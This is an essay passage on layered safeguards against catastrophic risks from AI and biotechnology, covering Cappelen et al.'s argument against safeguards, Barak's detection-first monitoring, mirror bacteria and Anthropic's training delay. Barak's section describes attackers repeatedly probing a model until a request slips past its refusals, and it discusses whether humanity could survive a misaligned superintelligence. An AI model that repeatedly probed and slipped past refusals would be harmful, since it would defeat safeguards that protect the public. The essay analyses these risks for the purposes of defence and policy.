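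Layered defence is weak when many people can make a devastating weapon, because there are more attempts to stop. Suppose a million people can make such a weapon, one in a million of them tries each year, and defences stop 99 percent of attempts. On average, one attempt succeeds per century. If the weapon becomes easy enough for 100 million people to make, an average of one attempt succeeds per year, even though defences still stop 99 percent of them.

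Bostrom concludes that only much stronger policing and global governance could stabilise a world with a black ball. He recognises that such powers could be terribly abused. The hypothesis assumes that no affordable defence exists against the technology. The technologies people have survived so far are weak evidence against black balls, because people in a world that had drawn one could not compile a list of them. Crawford's list of safe technologies is weak evidence for layers for the same reason.

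Policy partly determines how many people can engineer a pathogen. DNA screening and limits on the biological data used to train AI models keep that number down, and the need for laboratory skill still seemed to be a barrier in 2025. Screening and data limits matter more than their failure rates suggest, because they reduce the number of attempts that every later layer has to stop.

### Safeguards that let a danger grow

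Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety* (2024), go further than the other critics and argue that safeguards may make matters worse. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk won't prevent the fall, but it will help her climb higher before she falls, so it is kinder to refuse.

Their argument about AI has the same form. Its first premise is that a serious failure, meaning an event that directly kills at least 10,000 people, will happen at some point. The other premises are that the first failure is likely to be worse the more powerful AI is when it happens, and that safeguards postpone it until AI is more powerful. The conclusion is that people should not provide safeguards. They present the argument as a puzzle and invite readers to find the faulty premise.

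Suppose a safeguard might prevent the first failure altogether, but otherwise delays it and raises the death toll from 10,000 to a million. The safeguard reduces expected deaths only if it has more than a 99 percent chance of preventing the failure. If the later failure would be only twice as bad as the earlier one, anything above 50 percent is enough. The argument therefore holds only if failure is nearly certain or damage rises very steeply with AI's power.

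The argument against incremental safeguards also assumes that a lack of safeguards would hold AI back. There is some evidence that it can. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview but released a model of the same class to everyone once it had added safeguards, so the safeguards did, to some extent, make wider release possible. But if competitors would have released something similar anyway, AI would have advanced with or without the safeguards, and withholding them would only make a disaster happen sooner, without making it much less severe.

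Cappelen and colleagues argue that their reasoning holds even if people learn from a first failure, because it applies again each time the technology advances, and human institutions may be too slow to apply the lesson across many fast-changing systems. They also doubt that safety can ever be reliable enough, since preventing all harm requires great precision and almost any powerful action that goes astray does damage.

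These replies overlook the lessons that deliberate tests can provide before a disaster happens. Engineers in Idaho destroyed experimental reactors on purpose, and Wittmann and colleagues found holes in DNA screening without making any toxins.

Cappelen and colleagues make an important exception for measures that limit damage. They do not object to preparing an antiviral against a virus that an AI system might release, unless such measures encourage faster development. In the climbing story, these measures are a mat on the ground, whereas chalk helps the climber go higher. This distinction is useful for deciding what to fund. Vaccines, clean air and secure software are mats, while a filter that lets a company sell a stronger model may be partly chalk. Handles fixed to the rock would serve both purposes, since they help the climber up and give her something to grab if she slips.

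### The case for adding layers anyway

In an essay on The Roots of Progress, Crawford criticises some AI safety researchers for habitually rejecting any proposal that would not hold against the most powerful AI imaginable. He understands why they do it, since half-measures can create false confidence and hidden weaknesses may appear only in a disaster. But he calls their all-or-nothing thinking counterproductive and wants people to embrace every idea that adds any security.

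Crawford is right that a measure can be worthwhile without being final. DNA screening can stop ordinary criminals, who are the more immediate danger, even though it wouldn't stop a superintelligent AI. But his support for "every idea" goes too far, because some safeguards interfere with each other, as in nuclear plants, and some may offer no protection at all. His argument works best for measures that would reduce harm even if the most powerful systems defeated them and that don't give developers a reason to take larger risks.

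Barak's *Six Thoughts* also favours defence in depth over a single brilliant solution, and puts detection ahead of prevention. An attacker has to get past a model's refusals only once, but has to escape notice on every request if the developer is looking for suspicious users. Suppose an attacker makes fifty independent requests, each with a 5 percent chance of getting past a refusal. The attacker then has a 92 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The developer has the same chance of noticing the attacker if each request has a 5 percent chance of raising an alert.

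Detection is the best answer to attackers who keep searching for gaps, because each attempt gives defenders another chance to notice them. It works only if somebody acts on the alert before the attacker has what he needs. It also cannot catch misuse of an open-weight model on a private computer, and Barak acknowledges that monitoring threatens privacy.

Barak thinks humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence. He begins his argument with North Korea, whose leader he considers badly misaligned and which he says has more than 50 nuclear bombs. The comparison is reassuring only if the rest of the world stays stronger than the misaligned system. The rest of the world is stronger than North Korea, but Yudkowsky and Soares deny that it would stay stronger than a superintelligence.

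Two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, make a broader case for resilience in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change society over decades because organisations adopt new methods slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They argue that many defences belong outside the model. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't detect whether it is for marketing or fraud, but an email provider can scan it for fraud whether a person or a model wrote it. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that restricting AI to a few companies would create single points of failure, since many users would then rely on models with the same flaws.

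Narayanan and Kapoor's view depends on slow adoption, but attackers adopt new tools quickly. A criminal can use a tool as soon as he has access to it, without the approval, training and budget that a hospital needs. The rise in AI-assisted hacking in late 2026 is consistent with this concern. But the British finding that good security practice would have stopped nearly all the attacks supports Narayanan and Kapoor's main recommendation, at least for attacks of familiar kinds. Slow adoption is therefore a reason to start strengthening defences early rather than to assume there will be enough time.

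### Not building: the case of mirror bacteria

If layered defences might not be enough, it may be best not to build some technologies at all. The clearest current example is mirror bacteria. Many biological molecules come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Natural proteins consist almost entirely of left-handed amino acids, and DNA contains right-handed sugars. In a mirror bacterium, the amino acids would be right-handed and the sugars left-handed.

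Such a bacterium could be dangerous because living things recognise each other's molecules by shape. Immune proteins that bind to an ordinary bacterium might not bind to its mirror image, much as a left-hand glove doesn't fit a right hand. The viruses and many of the predators that keep natural bacteria in check would probably fail to control it too. A mirror bacterium might still be able to feed on nutrients that have no handedness, and so spread through soil, plants, animals and people.

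In December 2024, Adamala and 37 colleagues warned in *Confronting risks of mirror life* that nobody should create mirror bacteria without strong new evidence that they would be safe. They thought mirror bacteria were probably at least a decade away. Some of the group had been working towards mirror cells, which makes the warning more credible.

In terms of the formula p = c × g × e, response and resilience might offer little protection against mirror bacteria, so almost all the safety would have to come from never creating them. A few drugs without handedness might still treat patients, but nobody could treat every wild plant and animal. The fear may turn out to be exaggerated, as it was for most recombinant DNA. However, the scientists at Asilomar could test weakened bacteria in mice, whereas fully testing a mirror bacterium would require making one. Researchers can safely study only parts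 of the question, such as how immune cells react to individual mirror molecules.

Society would also lose little by stopping, because few laboratories work on mirror cells, no industry depends on them, and chemists can make useful mirror molecules without a living organism. This is a rare exception to Collingridge's dilemma, since scientists recognised the danger while the technology was still easy to abandon. A decision not to build mirror cells still needs layers of protection, such as funding rules and checks on orders for mirror components, in case someone ignores it.

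Almost none of these conditions hold for advanced AI. More than a billion people use it, several companies compete to improve it, and no clear line separates a safe model from a dangerous one. Yudkowsky and Soares nevertheless want an international halt. If they are right that a failed attempt would be fatal, a halt would be justified, but governments would need to verify that no country was secretly continuing. Wildavsky's objection also applies fully, because a halt would give up whatever medical and economic benefits the next models would bring.

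### Buying time

A delay is a more modest alternative. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

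Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, at most about 7 percent of the delay's length. Such a small effect is unsurprising, because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues and other companies have not stopped. The exact number deserves little weight because it comes from a model of AI progress, but one company's pause can hardly delay the world as much as it delays that company.

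Besides the 2 to 3 days of delay, the pause gives Anthropic's staff six weeks to secure their systems before training starts, which fits Collingridge's case for fixing problems while that is still easy. If the pause slows progress so little, it is also easier for a competitor to copy. A pause by all the leading developers would probably postpone dangerous capabilities by much more, but they would need a way to check that everyone complied.

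Time also matters more after a harm has begun to spread than before. If an outbreak doubles every 3 days, responding 3 days sooner halves its size. Delaying a dangerous capability by 3 days only adds 3 days to the adaptation buffer.

### Whether AI can speed up defence too

If AI sped up defenders as much as attackers, speed might matter less, but this depends on which steps AI can shorten. Suppose defenders need 30 days to find a software flaw, 10 to write a patch and 60 to get it installed everywhere, while attackers need 30 days to find the flaw and 10 to build an attack. If both start together, servers stay exposed for up to 60 days. If AI then makes finding flaws and writing code ten times faster for both sides, servers are still exposed for up to 60 days, because installing the patch takes as long as before.

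| | Attack ready | Last server patched | Exposed period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | Day 40 | Day 100 | 60 days |
| With AI for finding flaws and writing code | Day 4 | Day 64 | 60 days |
| The same, with installation also ten times faster | Day 4 | Day 10 | 6 days |

The faster tools alone don't shorten the exposed period, and easier attacks may make it more dangerous. Installing fixes faster does shorten it. Similarly, faster vaccine design would have saved little time against COVID-19 without faster trials and production. Barak likewise writes that discovering software vulnerabilities would help little without a system for delivering signed patches over the internet. Habits can take even longer to change than systems. Researchers knew of weaknesses in MD5, a method for checking that data is genuine, in 1996 and had practical attacks by 2004, yet many systems still used it in 2020.

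Some people hope to use AI to solve the alignment problem before deploying it widely. Barak doubts there will be time for this, because he expects companies to be using powerful AI throughout the economy by the time it can do expert safety research. So he proposes that developers always devote a fixed and sufficiently large share of their computing power to safety. This doesn't require anyone to recognise a decisive moment, as a plan to do safety first and products later would.

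Cappelen and colleagues also argue that even if attack and defence are evenly matched on average, each will sometimes be ahead, and as both grow stronger, a brief lead for attack could be enough to cause a disaster. But the lead has to last long enough for the harm to spread. In 2026, attackers using AI seem to have gained a lead over poorly protected organisations, and the damage was serious but limited, partly because victims could disconnect their systems and restore them.

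Software defenders benefit from being able to test their own code before release, get early access to strong models, and repair millions of machines at once. Defending against pathogens is harder because people can't be patched over the internet or restored from a backup. Installing protection before an attack is therefore especially valuable in biology. For example, an air filter that is already running when an outbreak starts has no response delay, however much AI has helped the attacker.
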